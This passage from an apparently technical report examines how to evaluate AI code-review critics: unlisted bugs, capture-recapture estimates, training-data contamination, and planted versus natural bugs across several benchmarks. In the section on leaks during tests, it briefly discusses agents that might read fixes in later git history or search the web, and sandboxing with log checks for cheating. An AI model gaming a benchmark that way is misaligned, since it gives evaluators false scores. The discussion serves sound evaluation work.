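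Closely related models give especially bad estimates. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 208, two more than the models found between them, but the set contained another 59 that both models missed. An evaluator who saw such close agreement between them on unfamiliar code might conclude that almost nothing was left to find.

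The estimate can also be far too high. In AACR-Bench, humans found 391 issues and models found 1,145, with 31 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 14,400, or 72 per pull request. That is hard to believe, because no pull request in the set changes more than 1,000 lines. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who specialize in different types of defect find fewer of the same ones, and people and models may have specialized in this way. The overlap also looks too small when two reports of the same bug are not recognized as duplicates. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to citations in a computer-checked proof, points out that ecologists have long dealt with misidentified animals. If the true overlap in AACR-Bench were 150 issues instead of 31, the estimate would drop to about 3,000. A stricter rule for matching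 findings to bugs therefore raises the estimate even if the code is unchanged.

Capture-recapture models can underestimate or overestimate the number of naturally occurring defects. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) used requirements documents that students had written for a real project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

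It is easier to estimate how often the next discovery will be new. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of sightings. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 sightings, this estimate averaged 29.3%, while the true share of future sightings that would involve an unseen bug was 27.7%. In AACR-Bench, 1,027 of the 1,274 sightings by models were of issues that only one model reported, which gives an estimate of 81%. If a seventh model behaved like a random draw from the same population, about four fifths of its real findings would be new. Models aren't random draws, and the missed duplicates inflate this figure too, but it suggests that the list of 1,505 is far from complete.

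There may be no meaningful total number of bugs. Repeated runs in *PROBE* fit a statistical model in which some bugs turn up nearly every time and the supply of rare ones is endless. Each further run adds bugs to the list, and the additions become more obscure.

### What fuller lists cost

The direct way to avoid counting real bugs as false alarms is to have someone judge the findings that match no listed bug. AACR-Bench needed more than 4,000 individual judgements for 200 pull requests, not counting the disagreements. *PROBE* used a panel of models instead, and instructed each judge to write a small program that demonstrates the bug on a realistic input. No critic had more than 8.1% of its findings match a bug that maintainers had fixed, but the panel confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings. As a check, a person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The person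 and the panel agreed on 93% of the findings that both could decide, but at least one of them couldn't decide on 49 of the 180.

Judging the unmatched findings improves the estimate of a critic's precision but can distort its recall. Suppose a critic finds 72 of 100 listed bugs, and a reviewer confirms 30 of its other findings. If the evaluator adds these 30 to the list, the critic's recall rises from 72% to 78% (102 of 130) because it had already found every bug that was added. The newly confirmed bugs should count towards its precision, but they should count towards recall only after other critics and people have had an equal chance to add the bugs they find.

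In pooling, several critics and people search the same code, reviewers check everything they report, and the confirmed findings become a common list. A contributing critic's recall on this list is an upper bound on its recall on all bugs, because the list contains all of its real findings but may not contain every bug. Each contributor adds to the reviewers' work, and a critic added later requires another round of checking.

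Adding similar reviewers to a pool also brings diminishing returns. In SecPRBench, three models together found 238 of the 265 flaws, a fourth brought the total to 241, and the other four added only one more. Changing the search method helped more. Opus 5.5 inside Anthropic's Defending Code harness completed 22 of the 23 tasks on which all eight models had failed, and found the flaw in six. Each successful review contained 14 to 32 findings, and across the benchmark the harness cost about ten times as much as ordinary use of the same model. Human reviewers are useful in a pool for the same reason. In CRBugBench, they did relatively better than the models on bugs that affect maintainability and worse on severe ones.

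Waiting for later fixes takes little work, but the critic under test will be obsolete by the time the list of bugs is reasonably full. *PROBE* froze 20 projects at the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It estimates from the rate of fixing that maintainers will have fixed between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs in those versions after five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 after ten. Even a critic that reported exactly the bugs that maintainers will eventually fix would therefore have an apparent precision of only 26% to 47% today.

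Waiting for maintainers to fix the bugs doesn't resolve the remaining disagreement either. At their current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that the agents reported would still be unfixed after ten years. Maintainers may not know about them or may lack the time, but some are probably too minor to bother with. A critic's precision could be high if every real fault counts but low if only faults worth fixing do, so the evaluator has to say which kind the score counts.

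To measure only false alarms, an evaluator can use clean controls, which are changes believed to contain no bugs. The search for bugs in a control can miss some, so both the fixed companions in SecPRBench and the clean half of SWR-Bench may still contain unlisted bugs. A more thorough search leaves fewer unexpected complaints from the critic to check, but it is practical mainly for small, simple changes, where a critic may also raise fewer false alarms than it would in daily work.

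An evaluator with no budget for any of this can still report apparent precision as a lower bound, provided the matches are sound. For the critic with 100 findings of which 10 match the list, that bound is 10%. Checking even a small random sample of the unmatched findings gives a much better estimate. If a reviewer checks 30 of the 90 and confirms 10, the best estimate is that 30 of the 90 are real, which puts precision at 40%, with a plausible range of about 27% to 56%.

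## Checking whether the critic has seen the bug before

A critic that has already met a public bug or its fix may score well on that bug and still do badly on a change that a developer submitted this morning. The answer can leak to the critic in four ways, shown here for the bug in the shop's shipping charge:

| Route | What the critic might meet | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The fix, the customer's bug report, or the current file with the comparison already corrected | The model can recite the fix, or does worse on bugs fixed after its training ended |
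| Later history in the test copy | A commit called "Fix shipping on orders of exactly 50 dollars" | The log of the critic's commands |
| Task text | A description that mentions complaints about shipping charges | The text itself |
| Web search during the test | The bug report on the project's website | The log of the critic's searches |

Training data helps only with the bugs that the critic happens to remember. Let *R* be the recall it would have from reading the code alone, and *m* the share of bugs it remembers well enough to name. If it is no more likely to remember easy bugs than hard ones, then:

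observed recall = R + m × (1 − R)

With *R* at 60% and *m* at 20%, the critic scores 68%, so memory adds 8 points. With *R* at 80% and the same *m*, the critic scores 84%. Memory adds only 4 points here because the critic would have found most of the remembered bugs anyway.

Leaks through the project's later history or web searches can do more damage than an answer in the task text. An agent that reads the fix in the later history could score close to 100% while a critic without tools gains nothing, which can reverse their ranking. An answer in the task text is visible to every critic, so it inflates all the scores but may leave their order unchanged.

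### Leaks during the test

An evaluator can completely prevent a critic from finding the bug in the Git history or by searching online. For CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues deleted later history, restricted internet access and told the agents not to cheat. They then checked the agents' logs with the help of AI and found no cheating. For SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues removed the entire Git history and allowed connections only to the model's provider.

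The stricter set-up is safer, but it may make critics look worse than they are. In daily work, a critic can look up why somebody wrote a line or how an outside library behaves. The errors in the CRBugBench logs included misunderstandings of outside libraries, some of which a web search might have prevented.

Leaks in the task text are best documented for SWE-bench, where the agent reads the GitHub issue. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that a GPT-4 agent wrote and that passed the tests. For 82 of them (32.67%), the issue or the comments below it contained the solution, and one SymPy issue included the exact code for the fix. The count covers only successful patches, so we can't tell from it how much the leaks helped.

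In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose fixes were probably missing from the models' training data. The issue contained a hint about the solution in 21 of the 61 tasks that the ten leading agents consistently solved, and in none of the 25 that the agents consistently failed. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, though tasks with hints may also be easier in other ways.

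A code critic normally sees the pull request's description but not the issue. A description written before anyone knew of the bug can't give it away. But the pull request's author may have edited the description later, or the evaluator may have written it with the fix at hand. A simple test is to give the critic the description without the code. If it can still identify the bug, then the description leaks the answer, the critic has memorized it, or the critic guessed well.

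### Bugs fixed before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. If memory helps a critic, it should find a smaller share of the bugs fixed after its cutoff than of those fixed before. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for five of the eight critics tested on SecPRBench. They couldn't make it for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6, whose training data runs to June 2026, the month of the newest fixes in the set, or for GLM 5.3, which has no documented cutoff.

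The mix of projects and bug types changed over time, so the comparison uses only combinations of project and bug type that occur both before and after the cutoff. It gives each combination the same weight in both periods.

| Critic | Cutoff | Bugs before / after | Recall before | Change after, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 121 / 75 | 71.3% | −9.6 (−22.0 to +2.4) |
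| MiniMax M3 | January 2026 | 121 / 75 | 42.7% | −9.7 (−22.4 to +2.9) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 16 February 2026 | 136 / 74 | 66.0% | −7.3 (−17.6 to +3.1) |
| GPT-6 sol | 20 April 2026 | 136 / 41 | 79.9% | +2.6 (−5.7 to +11.1) |
| GPT-6 luna | 18 May 2026 | 104 / 28 | 63.6% | −6.5 (−26.5 to +13.9) |

Four critics did somewhat worse on the newer bugs and one did slightly better, but the interval for every change includes zero. The results are compatible with no contamination or with a great deal of it. Sonnet 5, for example, could have lost as much as 22 points. On average, scores fell by about 6 points. Distinguishing a drop of that size from chance would require nearly 500 bugs on each side of the cutoff, and SecPRBench has 265 in total.

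Four of the five critics did worse, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they reviewed many of the same bugs. If the bugs fixed in the spring of 2026 were harder, every critic would do worse on them, whether or not it remembered earlier bugs. A better test would compare two critics with different training cutoffs. Bugs fixed between 16 February and 20 April are new to GPT-5.6 sol but may be familiar to GPT-6 sol. If GPT-6 sol's lead were unusually large on those bugs, memory would be a likely reason. SecPRBench has at most a few dozen of them, which is too few for a firm answer.

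The date of a fix is also a poor guide to what a model has seen. A fix from before the training cutoff may never have entered the training data, and a bug fixed after the cutoff may have been publicly reported months earlier. Many bugs fixed after the cutoff had also been in the code for years, so the model may have been trained on the faulty version as ordinary working code. If this makes a critic less likely to flag that code, its recall on the newer bugs will be too low, and the drop in recall at the cutoff will overstate how much memory helped on the older ones.

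### Asking a model what it remembers

An evaluator can also test directly whether a model remembers a fix. In its February 2026 study, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified over 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had the answers, so when a model seemed to remember a fix strongly, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models reproduced some fixes or issue texts. Given only a Django task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change to the rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence about a login function that should not query the database when the username is missing, and it wrote the exact condition that the developer had added. Anyone might have guessed half of this condition from the hint, but the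 other half checks for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

Memory can also show in a model's reasoning. While working on another Django task, GPT-5.2 noted that the `edit_only` parameter had been added around version 4.1. The hidden tests required this parameter, but it wasn't explicitly requested in the issue.

OpenAI gives no overall rate, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does. People revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and noted when the model produced specific details it hadn't been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and produced details of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The higher figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well can sometimes guess, so the lower figure is better evidence that the model remembers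 the particular fix.

A model that fails to recite a fix may still recognise the bug when it sees the code. A probe for critics could give the title of the change that introduced the bug and ask what was wrong with it, without showing the code. In the shop example, a critic might guess from the title "Charge shipping on orders under 50 dollars" that the change mishandles orders of exactly 50. The evaluator would therefore need to ask the same question about bugs fixed after the cutoff, to measure how often the critic guesses correctly without remembering the bug.

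### Defects4J and the traces of a fix

Models with public weights allow a finer test, because an evaluator can see the probability they assign to each next token, which is a word or part of one. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, used this on Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs from 2014. They gave models the repaired files and calculated the average

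negative log-likelihood = −(1 ÷ n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities of the *n* tokens that actually appear. A low value means that the model finds the text easy to predict.

CodeGen-Multi, a model from 2022, had a value of 0.15 on Defects4J, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% per token, compared with about 43% on new Java projects. Given the first lines of one repaired function, it also continued the text word for word, including the developers' comments. The newer Llama 3.1 showed much weaker signs of memorization. Its 70-billion-parameter version predicted Defects4J only slightly better than GitBug-Java, a more recent set of bugs.

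A model can be familiar with a file without having seen its fix. Wu and colleagues tested whether measures based on token probabilities could detect which fixes a model had seen. They used models trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code, so they could check the results against the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the measures did little better than chance. One Astropy fix, for example, only replaces the value `1` with `right`, which hardly affects the probability of the surrounding code.

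BenchChecker tests whether a model can complete rare words that recur in a project. Success suggests that the project was in the training data. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the cutoff. The Stack v2 contains the repaired code for 78.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 71.8% of those in Defects4J. A model trained on it has seen the correct versions of these files, even if it never saw the repairs presented as fixes, so it may notice the difference when it reviews an older version.

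Removing the tasks that BenchChecker flags lowers agents' scores, partly because the remaining tasks are harder. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. If the remaining tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the whole benchmark, its score would be about 77.6%, so most of the drop comes from difficulty rather than memory. The best GPT-4 entry fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, and adjusting for difficulty raises its score only to about 15%, so GPT-4 probably did benefit from having seen the flagged tasks before.

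Wu and colleagues take the smaller effect in newer models as a sign that they generalise better. The effect would also shrink if newer models remembered just as much as older ones, because memory adds less to the score of a model that can already solve most of the tasks. A recent model may also have seen the bugs in the unflagged tasks, either in an earlier copy of the code or in a discussion of the bug. Most of the fixes for these tasks are old, and BenchChecker passes the tasks because the code has since changed.

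Bugs in agent-written patches have this problem too. The agent may have made its mistake last week, but the issue, the fix and the tests have been public for years. In their audit of patch correctness, Wu and colleagues point out that even hidden tests may concern material that a model saw in training. In the Pylint task described earlier, a critic that has memorized the function name `get_annotation` could correctly predict that a patch without it will fail the tests, even if the patch works.

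### Private code

A company's private code should not be in a model's training data, so it is an obvious control. Yang and colleagues ran four of their best critics on the private tasks in CRBugBench, which come from two company repositories. Performance fell by up to 25.5%, possibly because the critics could no longer rely on memory.

But the share of bugs visible in the diff was also 23.3 percentage points lower in the private code. At the odds of detection given earlier, a critic that finds 50% of the bugs not visible in the diff would find about 72% of the visible ones, so the difference in visibility would lower its recall by about 5 points (0.233 × 22). This agrees with the study's estimate that visibility explains 20% of the gap.

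We can't assume that memory alone explains the other 80%. The private repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones, and reviewing them often requires knowledge of the company's products. A critic may do better on a famous public project because it has memorized the bug or because it has learned how the project works. Knowing how the project works also helps the critic review that project's next pull request, though it won't help with a company's private code.

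To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could match private and public bugs by visibility, size of change and type, and then compare the critic's recall on public bugs from before and after its training cutoff. If recall is low on the private bugs but equally high on old and new public ones, general familiarity with the project is the more likely explanation. For a company that only wants to know how well a critic will do on its own code, the private score is the right one to use, whatever the cause. But outsiders can't check that score, and the company has to send its code to the model's provider or run the critic on its own machines.

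### New bugs and disguised code

Rolling benchmarks such as SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench keep adding recent issues, so each new model faces some it can't have seen. Scores from before and after an update are hard to compare because the tasks differ. Aleithan and colleagues' GPT-4 agent resolved 3.97% of issues on SWE-bench, after they discounted suspicious patches, and 0.55% of issues newer than the models' cutoffs. But a simpler system based on GPT-3.5 rose from 0.17% to 0.55%, which memorization can't explain. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites another study in which OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench, but the tasks differed there too.

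New bugs also accumulate slowly. SecPRBench has 82 bugs fixed between February and June 2026, or about 16 a month. At that rate, collecting the 500 newer bugs needed for a clear cutoff test would take about two and a half years, and the critic would be obsolete by then. Collecting from more projects would speed this up. If the change that introduced the bug must also be recent, the set will contain only bugs that somebody found quickly.

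Evaluators can also disguise the old code. Chen and colleagues rewrote the issue descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some code without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' solve rates on SWE-bench Verified then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of the changes tested separately. This method controls for difficulty much better than a comparison with private code because the underlying bug stays the same.

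But good names also help a programmer who has never seen the project, and a name like `LedgerSuite` is a poor guide to code that handles database queries. As a check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. Its success rate stayed at 17.27%, or 19 tasks, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder by itself. The sample is too small to be sure, because GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes when SWE-bench Verified was disguised, and the same proportional loss here would have been only four or five tasks.

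The evaluator could compare the critic's recall on the original and disguised versions of each bug, using bugs fixed after its training cutoff as a control. If disguising the bugs lowers recall more for the older ones, that would be good evidence of memorization.

### Whether planting avoids the problem

A planted bug has no earlier report or fix for the critic to remember, but the code around it may be well known. If somebody changes `>=` to `>` in a popular library, a critic that remembers the original may notice the altered line without understanding why it is wrong. CodeGen-Multi could continue a function from Defects4J word for word, so it would probably have assigned a low probability to a changed token there. Memory could plausibly inflate scores on planted bugs in this way, but the studies of memorisation tested whether models could reproduce code, not whether critics notice alterations.

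An evaluator can use harmless edits to test whether a critic is reacting to the fault or only to the alteration. In the shop example, `order.total >= 50` could become `not order.total < 50`, which has the same effect. If the critic objects to such edits about as often as to planted bugs, it is probably reacting to the alteration. The test is most useful when the critic reviews a whole file, since a diff would show the edited line anyway.

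Planting bugs in private or newly written code prevents the critic from finding them by comparing the code with a memorized original. In the CriticGPT study, for example, contractors altered answers written by ChatGPT rather than files from well-known projects. Once the evaluator publishes the altered code and the answer key, however, later models may train on both.

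## What planting controls, and how far the two kinds of score agree

An evaluator who plants a bug knows what is wrong with the code before the critic starts. Suppose a developer at the invented shop plants one by changing `order.total >= 50` to `order.total > 50`. The developer can write down which line is wrong and why, keep the original file as a control, and choose a subtler bug if this one proves too easy. With a natural bug, the evaluator has to work out the cause and make the control afterwards, and can't adjust the difficulty.

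But not every edit creates a bug. If all the shop's prices are in whole dollars, changing `order.total >= 50` to `order.total > 49` makes no difference to any customer. Software testers call a deliberately altered program a mutant, and they call it an equivalent mutant if it still behaves like the original. No general method can recognise every equivalent mutant, but an evaluator can keep only the edits that make a test fail. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses this rule for bugs that language models plant for other models to repair.

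The unaltered copy helps the evaluator count false alarms and also recognize complaints that have nothing to do with the planted bug. If the shop's code has an old, unlisted bug, both copies contain it, and a critic that reports it will probably do so in both.

To tune the difficulty, an evaluator can try out each bug on a critic first. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce their rule that a critic should miss each planted bug at least once in three attempts, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers themselves. If *c* is the chance that the critic finds a bug in one attempt, then:

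chance that the bug passes the check = 1 − c³

Suppose the contractors plant equal numbers of bugs that the critic finds 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and discard those that fail the check. The critic's average recall is 50% on all the bugs and 36% on those that remain. The recall of a critic with different weaknesses would fall less, so the remaining bugs should not be used to compare other critics with the one that helped select them.

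### What CriticGPT gained from planted bugs, and what it lost

McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on whether it was complete or contained quibbles. When raters compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more when the answer had a planted bug and came with a description of it.

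This comparison varies both whether the bug was planted and how well it was described, because nobody had selected the ordinary answers for having a well-described fault. Raters might agree just as well on natural bugs with equally good descriptions. But describing a planted bug takes almost no extra work, since whoever planted it already knows what it is.

Planted bugs also helped in training. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect that disagreement among raters caused this, because the training relies on a second model that learns to predict the ratings. The evidence is limited, since GPT-4 stood in for the human raters in this test. The test also doesn't show that planted bugs are better training material than carefully described natural bugs, which the researchers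 didn't try.

Training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rarer among them. The version without the search step did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. Testing only on planted bugs could not have revealed this, because the test would have lacked the same types of error as the training.

The critics' lead over people was also larger on planted bugs. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural ones. Training on planted bugs may explain part of this difference. The natural bugs were also easier for people to spot, so the human critiques were probably better on those bugs.

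### Natural and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

Mahmud's comparison of hardware modules, from November 2026, is more direct. Each of the 42 designs had a correct module, a version with a natural bug made by a language model, and a version with a planted bug made by a single mutation operator. The twelve models judged each module separately against the same specification. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), the totals given earlier.

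The critics also wrongly rejected 22.0% of the correct modules in the natural half of the test and 20.6% in the planted half. Because the correct modules were the same in both halves, the small difference indicates how much the answers vary between runs, and planting bugs in these designs could reveal nothing new about false alarms.

Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than planted ones:

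| Model | Natural bugs missed, of 42 | Planted bugs missed, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 |

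The weakest model made nearly a third of the misses on natural bugs, but the pattern remains without it (19 against 5). Mahmud's test on the pooled results puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance alone at less than one in a thousand. That figure is probably too low, because the 504 judgments cover only 42 natural bugs, each judged by all twelve models, and a few hard bugs could account for many of the misses. No single model's results show a reliable difference. An evaluator would need nearly 400 bugs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size in one critic.

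A critic that rejects almost everything will show no gap between natural and planted bugs. GPT-4.1 missed only one of each, but it rejected between 43% and 48% of the correct modules. Mahmud then asked the models to trace the logic step by step and give their reasons before their verdict. On the full set of 114 designs, this cut GPT-4.1's false rejections from 59% to 19%, but raised its share of missed bugs from 1.8% to 8.8%. The low miss rates in the table therefore depend partly on how readily each model rejects code.

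The table also scores only the models' verdicts, not their explanations. When Mahmud had other models check the explanations on the 114 designs, they found that the models had named the real defect in 94% of their correct "buggy" verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining only 41%. Two of the judging models rated explanations from their own model families more favourably, so a third model settled their disagreements and a person checked every explanation labelled false. Mahmud did not repeat this check for the mutants, so we don't know whether the models also explained planted bugs better.

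### An audit that removed an apparent blind spot

Nine of Mahmud's twelve models missed none of the natural bugs from a code-writing model that had received extra training, once three modules were excluded. With those modules included, most of the models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from that source, which made natural bugs seem even harder to find. Mahmud traced these misses to the three modules, whose logic was correct. Each contained an instruction that told the simulator to wait, and the delay made the output arrive too late for the test.

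Errors like this affect natural bugs more than planted ones, because a mutant starts from code that has already passed the test. The comparison on 42 designs leaves out the six bad pairs that the audit found, but any that remain could still affect it. One more correct module labeled "buggy" could account for up to 11 of the 28 missed natural bugs, since every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash missed at least one. Even then, the models would have missed more natural bugs than planted ones, 17 compared with 9.

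The natural bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are no longer current. Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If so, planted bugs would understate the difficulty of finding natural bugs by more than this study suggests.

### From 0.847 to 0.066

A June 2026 comparison by Kumar and colleagues found a far larger gap. They tested five critics on 100 planted bugs and on 50 bug-fix pull requests from eight well-known projects. They scored the critics by F1:

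F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Critic | F1 on planted bugs | F1 on natural bugs | Findings per natural sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 | 2.0 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 | 0.9 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests on planted bugs may overstate a critic's ability by a factor of up to twelve. However, the two sets differ in much more than where the bugs came from.

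The planted diffs had a median of 5 lines and the natural ones a median of 117. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor of the score, since Haiku's F1 was 0.657 on diffs under 10 lines and 0.043 on diffs over 150. But no planted diff was longer than 40 lines and only two natural diffs were shorter than 50, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the bug's origin. Among the natural diffs alone, F1 fell only from 0.070 to 0.043 between diffs of 50 to 150 lines and longer ones.

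The reference bugs are an even bigger problem. Kumar and colleagues treated each block of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, and nobody described the natural bugs by hand. Their totals imply about 340 reference bugs in the 150 samples. If each planted sample has one, the 50 natural samples have about 240, or nearly five each. The fix for the shop's receipts could produce three reference bugs, including one for a change in spacing. A critic that correctly described one real bug per fix and wrote nothing else would have 100% precision but only 21% recall, for an F1 of about 0.35.

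The published figures also make it possible to estimate how much unlisted bugs matter. Haiku wrote about 100 findings on the natural samples, and about 11 of them must have matched a reference bug to give an F1 of 0.066. Its score under different assumptions would be:

| Assumption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 11% | 5% | 0.07 |
| All the unmatched findings are real bugs | 100% | 5% | 0.09 |
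| Each fix repairs one bug, and the 11 matches are for different fixes | 11% | 22% | 0.15 |
| Both | 100% | 22% | 0.36 |

Correcting only for unlisted bugs makes little difference to F1 here, because the long list of reference bugs keeps recall low regardless of precision. Counting each fix as one bug roughly doubles F1. Even with both corrections, which are very generous to the critic, F1 is less than half of the 0.847 scored on planted bugs.

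More fundamentally, it is unclear which code the critics saw, because Kumar and colleagues don't say whether they reversed the fixes or went back to the bug-introducing changes. If the critics were shown the fixes as they were merged, the reference bugs were in the lines being deleted. A good critic would have had no reason to report those bugs, so F1 would not measure bug detection.

Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real pull requests and 136 reference comments curated by people. Haiku's F1 there was 0.364, more than five times its 0.066 on their own natural set. The projects, the judge and the kinds of comment all differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better labels. But the difference suggests that the low score on the natural set comes mostly from how that set was built. Planted bugs were probably easier in this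 study too, though by much less than a factor of twelve.

### How the planting method affects the difference

Both comparisons used mutation operators to plant bugs, and both found the planted bugs easier than natural ones. But in the CriticGPT study, the hand-planted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones. Which kind is harder therefore depends on how the bugs were planted. It also depends on which natural bugs are included, and the CriticGPT study included only those that a person had already noticed.

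Difficulty can vary a lot even among simple operators. In the larger set of 50 mutants from which Mahmud drew the 42, the models missed 5.0% (6 of 120) when the mutation swapped the two outcomes of a condition, almost the same as the 5.6% for natural bugs. They missed none (0 of 132) when it replaced one logical connector, such as "and", with another. An evaluator could nearly close the gap between planted and natural bugs, or widen it, by choosing different operators.

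Some planted bugs are hard to find because the diff doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, Kumar and colleagues planted database queries that become slow when there is a lot of data, but a short diff doesn't show how large a table is. Four of their five critics found no performance bugs in either kind of sample, and the fifth found 4.5%.

Language models can plant more varied bugs than operators can. According to *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the default operators of two common tools cover only 10 of the paper's 23 bug types. For example, they don't produce missing checks or calls to functions that don't exist in the installed version of a library. In an early trial, leading models repaired at least 90% of the operator-style bugs, too many to tell which model was better. The final benchmark instead has a model read the task description and plant a mistake that a programmer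 might make.

The model used to plant the bugs also matters. On a set of single-line bugs, the tested models repaired 83.1% of those planted by GPT-5.1-Codex, 75.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.6% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark also discards bugs that at least seven of nine models repair perfectly, which removed 1,838 of 7,589 examples. Such choices can change a score considerably, although these figures are for repair with tests that reveal the fault, and a critic's recall could differ.

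### Whether people can tell planted bugs from natural ones

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also reports a test suggesting that its bugs look natural. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience saw 100 of its programs and 100 from another benchmark, and judged whether each bug was natural or planted by a model. They were right 55.0% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

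However, the other 100 programs came from *DebugBench* (2024), which collected solutions from the programming site LeetCode and used GPT-4 to plant bugs in them. The programmers were therefore comparing planted bugs with other planted bugs, so we would expect them to score about 50% even if both kinds looked obviously artificial. A proper test would use natural bugs from programs of similar length and purpose.

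McAleese and colleagues tested for traces of tampering differently, by training models to detect whether someone had altered a piece of code. Small models did poorly, while larger ones did steadily better. Small models could probably have detected a crude change of style, so the result is good evidence against simple giveaways. It doesn't show that the planted bugs resemble natural ones, since a larger model may succeed by finding the bug itself.

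### The older debate about mutants

Software testers have long used mutants to judge a set of tests, on the theory that tests that catch many mutants also catch many real bugs. Andrews and two co-authors (2005) compared mutants, hand-planted faults and real faults, and concluded that mutants were similar to real faults. Hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect, as they later did in the CriticGPT study. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) points out that an evaluator who uses hand-planted faults can therefore underestimate how good a set of tests is.

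*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code each set ran. However, some real faults are not coupled to mutants. A real fault is coupled to a mutant if tests that catch the mutant also tend to catch the fault. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) sums up evidence that about 27% of real faults are not coupled to common mutants. Real faults also typically involve more code than mutants and are rarely equivalent to one. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) describes whether mutants resemble real faults as still an open question for deep-learning programs, whose results can vary from run to run.

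These results don't settle whether mutants are suitable for scoring a critic, because mutants can be a fair way to compare sets of tests and still be too easy for critics. A test detects a fault only through what the program does when it runs. A test order of exactly 50 dollars exposes the shop's wrong shipping charge whether the fault is one wrong symbol or a misunderstanding spread over three functions. A critic has to find the fault by reading the code, and the wrong symbol is probably easier to notice.

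### Whether the two scores rank critics in the same order

An evaluator who only wants to choose between critics could accept planted bugs that are too easy, as long as the better critic still scored higher. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

In Mahmud's study, ranking the twelve models by accuracy gives nearly the same order with either kind of bug (the rank correlation is about 0.95). But half of each accuracy score comes from the same correct modules, and the models differ mainly in how many of these they reject, so the agreement mostly reflects false alarms. The models missed too few bugs of either kind to be ranked reliably by recall.

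In Kumar and colleagues' study, Haiku came first on both kinds of bug, but Minimax came second on one and last on the other. The rank correlation between the two kinds of score is only about 0.3. With five critics and doubtful labels for the natural bugs, this is weak evidence of a real disagreement. Haiku also beat Sonnet on the Martian benchmark, so at least that part of the ranking was the same on a separate set.

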